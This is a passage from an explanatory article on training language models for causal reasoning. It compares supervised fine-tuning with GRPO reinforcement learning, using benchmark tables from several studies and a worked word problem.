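Dai and colleagues also trained three models on CauGym's data and gave them the same seven outside tests as the models trained on UniCo and CDCR. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 58.4% to 60.2%, Qwen3-8B's from 59.6% to 63.3% and Olmo-3-7B's from 56.8% to 57.3%. Qwen3-4B gained 6.2 points on CaLM, one of the seven tests, and an average of about one point on the other six, though it lost nearly five points on CounterBench.

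These results are better evidence about the questions than about reinforcement learning, because Dai and colleagues used the questions for SFT. As with CDCR's data, they also repeated the questions many times to match the amount of training on UniCo. A model trained on CauGym with GRPO might do better on the other benchmarks. But even on CaLM, SFT helped Qwen3-4B much less than it had helped Chen and colleagues' model, which went from 27% to 70%. Qwen3-4B started from 59%, so it had less to learn about what the test required.

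### When the starting model is too weak

A fairer comparison of the methods requires questions with unambiguous answers. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the model a complete causal graph with ten yes/no variables and every probability in it. The model must find the probability of one variable, to within 0.01, after an observation, an intervention or both.

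The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each time on 8,000 questions from a single level of the ladder. The models trained with GRPO reasoned before answering, while those in the main SFT runs learned to answer directly. The table shows accuracy on new questions from the level used in training, excluding those where the observation or intervention makes no measurable difference.

| Level | Size | Untrained, with reasoning | SFT, answers only | GRPO |
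|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5% | 56.4% | 50.0% |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0% | 58.2% | 90.4% |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4% | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| Association | 3B | 7.2% | 36.0% | 26.3% |
| Association | 7B | 18.6% | 40.4% | 57.4% |
| Association | 32B | 58.7% | 48.0% | 78.0% |
| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7% | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3% | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0% | 18.1% | 16.4% |

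Questions about association are harder than questions about intervention here, which reverses the usual order. After an observation, the model has to reason backwards to what probably caused it, whereas after an intervention it only has to reason forwards to the effects.

GRPO beat SFT in every row where the untrained model was right at least 18% of the time, and lost in all the others. The exact threshold probably means little, but the pattern is expected from GRPO's arithmetic, because a model that almost never succeeds seldom produces a correct solution for training to strengthen.

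Although SFT had some wins with the 3B model, it did little to teach the model to solve harder problems. The SFT model scored 98% on the easiest intervention questions, where at most two variables matter, but 12% on those with three or four relevant variables. It had learned to find answers that need little or no calculation. The 3B model trained with GRPO did no better on the harder questions, and the share of its sampled solutions to intervention questions that made no attempt to add up the possibilities rose from 36% before training to 80% afterwards. Working through the problem had so rarely earned a reward that guessing did just as well.

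The larger models learned to calculate more carefully. A solver can write one sum over every combination of the relevant variables, or eliminate one or two variables at a time. On the hardest intervention questions, the 7B model eliminated variables gradually in 40% of its solutions before GRPO and almost all of them afterwards. The share of its intervention solutions with a mistake in the derivation, such as treating an intervention as an observation, fell from 40% to 16%. Another model, o4-mini, made these judgements from 80 solutions per level. When Lu and colleagues checked its judgements about mistakes, they matched one researcher's on 25 of 30 solutions.

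GRPO's lead comes partly from reasoning before answering. To measure that part, Lu and colleagues had the 7B model attempt each training question 32 times and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, much as CauSim did. This raised its intervention score to 75.8%, closing about half of the gap between answer-only SFT and GRPO. On association questions, it scored 40.4%, no better than after fine-tuning on answers alone. GRPO still led by about 15 points on intervention and 17 on association. Some of that lead may come from GRPO's larger number of attempts, roughly 1.9 million compared with 256,000 for the fine-tuning.

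### What carried over between levels of the ladder

The most informative result for the scarcity argument comes from training on one level and testing on another. With GRPO on association questions alone, the 7B model's accuracy on intervention questions rose from 51.0% to 87.5%. Training directly on interventions raised it only three points further. Association questions have no causal content, so over 90% of the improvement came from practice unrelated to interventions. The model could apparently already interpret interventions but was weak at long probability calculations. UniCo's similar gains at every level of the ladder support this explanation.

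On counterfactuals, however, no method took any model above 20%. The usual way to solve these problems is to draw the graph twice, once for what happened and once for what would have happened, and let both copies share background factors. Lu and colleagues saw no model attempt this in the solutions they read. Explaining the method in the prompt and then training with GRPO didn't help either.

The models could answer counterfactual questions when the rules were exact. On 790 such questions adapted from CLadder, the untrained 32B model scored 99%. GRPO raised the 7B model's score from 67% to 85%, even though it had trained the model only on the harder, probabilistic kind. The difficulty therefore lay in updating the probabilities of many background factors and then carrying the results through a second version of the graph, rather than in understanding what a counterfactual is.

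### From code to word problems

GRPO also carried over better to unfamiliar problems in experiments by Vashishtha and colleagues. Each training question gives one result of a short program with a hidden number and asks what the program could have returned for a different input. SFT trained the models to imitate a 32B model's reasoning, while GRPO rewarded them only for giving exactly the right set of possible results. The table shows how often the models gave the right set.

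| Test | 1.5B untrained | 1.5B SFT | 1.5B GRPO | 7B untrained | 7B SFT | 7B GRPO | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of function | 5% | 44% | 20% | 14% | 59% | 68% | 69% |
| Longer functions | 13% | 32% | 40% | 28% | 42% | 58% | 78% |
| Three hidden numbers | 7% | 21% | 25% | 18% | 23% | 36% | 48% |
| "While" loops | 1% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 63% |

On the training task, the weakest model learned far more from SFT than from GRPO, which fits Lu and colleagues' results. GRPO did better than SFT on every unfamiliar kind of function, at both model sizes. The paper's abstract states that SFT lowers accuracy outside the training distribution, but the table shows this only for the 7B model on loops. SFT helped on longer functions and those with several hidden numbers, though less than GRPO did. GRPO improved performance on loops, but only to 8%, while the teacher scored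 63%.

The contrast was clearest on the word problems, where only GRPO's gains carried over. GRPO improved all three model sizes, including a 3B model, from untrained scores of 9%, 22% and 39%. In one problem, Ravi orders six catering trays for a total of $353.88. Each tray costs $68 less a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee. The model has to work out how much eleven trays would have cost.

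The solver is meant to infer the hidden fee. Six trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88 after the discount, which leaves $3.00 of the $353.88 bill, or 50 cents per tray. Eleven trays would then cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 5.50 = $648.78. But every part of this bill is proportional to the number of trays, so a solver can get the same answer without inferring the fee, by dividing $353.88 by six and multiplying by eleven. Other problems in the set have a flat fee, which rules out this shortcut, but success on problems like Ravi's is evidence of better arithmetic rather than of counterfactual reasoning.

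Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the plan and the calculations in each solution separately. Models trained with GRPO had the best plans on all four kinds of code. They usually inferred the hidden number from the observed result, changed the input and recomputed. Their remaining mistakes on loops and multiple hidden numbers were mostly in the calculations. SFT models planned well on familiar functions but often abandoned the method on new ones, for instance by assuming the hidden number was 3.

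The SFT models copied another model's reasoning while the GRPO models developed their own, so the training method is not the only difference between them. A 1.5B model may simply struggle to imitate a 32B model's long solutions. Lu and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because the 7B model learned from its own solutions, and GRPO still did better overall. The one exception was on association questions after training on interventions, where the model that had imitated its own solutions scored 42% and the GRPO model scored 40%.

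### A new skill or a more reliable one?

GRPO can strengthen only what a model already produces at least occasionally, so on the simplest view it draws out existing skills without adding new ones. Two results support this view. In CauSim, untrained models nearly caught up with trained ones when allowed several attempts, although the training there was fine-tuning. On Lu and colleagues' counterfactual questions, the models never tried the right method, and reinforcement learning didn't lead them to it.

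But a model that becomes more reliable at each step can solve many more multi-step problems. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves 17% of such problems. At 90% per step, it solves 59%. The 7B model's accuracy on the hardest intervention questions rose from 16% to 59%, so a moderate improvement in ordinary steps would be enough to explain what looks like a new ability.

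Worked examples can teach a model a method that it never tries by itself, and reinforcement learning can then train the model to use it reliably. CauGym's training followed this order. On the probability of necessity, the warm-up on worked examples raised the model's accuracy from 1% to 79%, and GRPO then raised it to 93%. Chen and colleagues didn't run GRPO without the warm-up, so they don't show how much of the final result depended on it. But only 1% of attempts succeeded before the warm-up, so without it most groups of eight attempts would have contained no correct solution to learn from.
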